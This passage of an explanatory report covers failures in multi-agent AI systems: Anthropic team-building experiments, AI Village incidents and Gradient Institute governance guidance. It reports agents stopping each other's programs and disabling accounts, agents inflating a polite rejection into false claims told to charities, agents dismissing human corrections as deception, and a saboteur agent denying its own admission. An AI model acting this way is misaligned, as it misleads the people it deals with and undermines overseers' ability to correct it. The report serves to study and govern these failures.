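The share of pull requests that were merged fell as teams grew, most steeply for the two oldest models. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they abandoned many after conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided these conflicts by hardly working together, so their high share of merged pull requests is weak evidence of cooperation.

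All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and people could not understand their interfaces. Agents can therefore combine their code and still produce a bad program. Anthropic also tried telling the agents which kinds of teams to form, or appointing one as chief executive, but neither made much difference. Cursor's experience with planners and workers suggests that roles can help, but Cursor had also changed how agents received tasks and when they started fresh.

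Agents running on the same model also tended to make the same choices. In an early version of the game test, 30 agents started at once, and 18 created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, with each agent working on its own project. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate.

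Agents that make similar choices can overload a system even when each choice would be harmless alone. In a test with a shared queue for computing jobs, agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on common practices, but whether that works depends on the model and its instructions. Anthropic also expects agents with different models and histories to make more varied choices.

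Conflicting instructions caused a different kind of failure. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began stopping each other's programs and disabling each other's accounts. Claude Mythos 5 agents eventually agreed on a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. A record of each agent's instructions could have revealed the conflict at the start, but someone would still have had to choose the language.

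### False memories in the AI Village

The AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies work together for weeks at a time, has produced some of the clearest natural examples of false claims spreading through shared records. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The project had grown to 27 agents, which worked eight hours a day and shared a chat, email and documents.

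After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, it writes a shorter version. A summary may record that the agent checked a document thoroughly but leave out what it was unsure about. The agent can often correct this omission within a session by rereading its action log, but after several summaries only the conclusion remains.

In one project, the agents built a website to help people find out which benefits they could claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International replied with a polite and probably automatic rejection. The agents took this as evidence that the tool was useful and saved that to memory as something to mention in later messages. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of over 100 million people and had cut its screening time by 90%. The agents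 based each new version of the claim on their own earlier record and never went back to Heifer's reply.

In another incident, the agents spent a day searching for a document that did not exist. When people told them so, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. They took their own logs of the search as evidence that the document existed.

Good records did not always prevent confusion. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat to being a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent presented the time-stamped message, but some agents could not find it and began to doubt the evidence. The agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information.

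Kozobarich selected these incidents from a project without controls, so they do not show how often such errors occur. They do show that errors nobody planted can also spread this way. The Heifer claim became more detailed and persuasive at each step, much like the false freight figure.

### Official guidance on spreading failures

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (published August 2026) addresses who can stop a failure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote the report for the Australian government's industry department. It describes controls that organisations can use and makes no policy recommendations.

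The report sorts systems by how much common governance their agents have. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may work under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. Before deploying a system, an organisation should identify which type it has, select controls suited to its risks and decide whether to go ahead. Once the system is running, the organisation should keep governing it and recognise which failures its own controls cannot address.

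An earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), covers teams of agents controlled by one organisation. It describes six kinds of failure, including errors that cascade from agent to agent, failures shared by agents built on similar models, and conformity. It recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually moving to settings where a failure could do more harm.

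An organisation that controls the whole team can add gates, restrict write access to the shared record and keep every trace. It has fewer options when another organisation runs some of the agents. If a supplier's agent reports the wrong figure for a freight bill, the company can check it against its own accounts, but it cannot inspect the agent's trace or change how the agent works unless the supplier has agreed to this.
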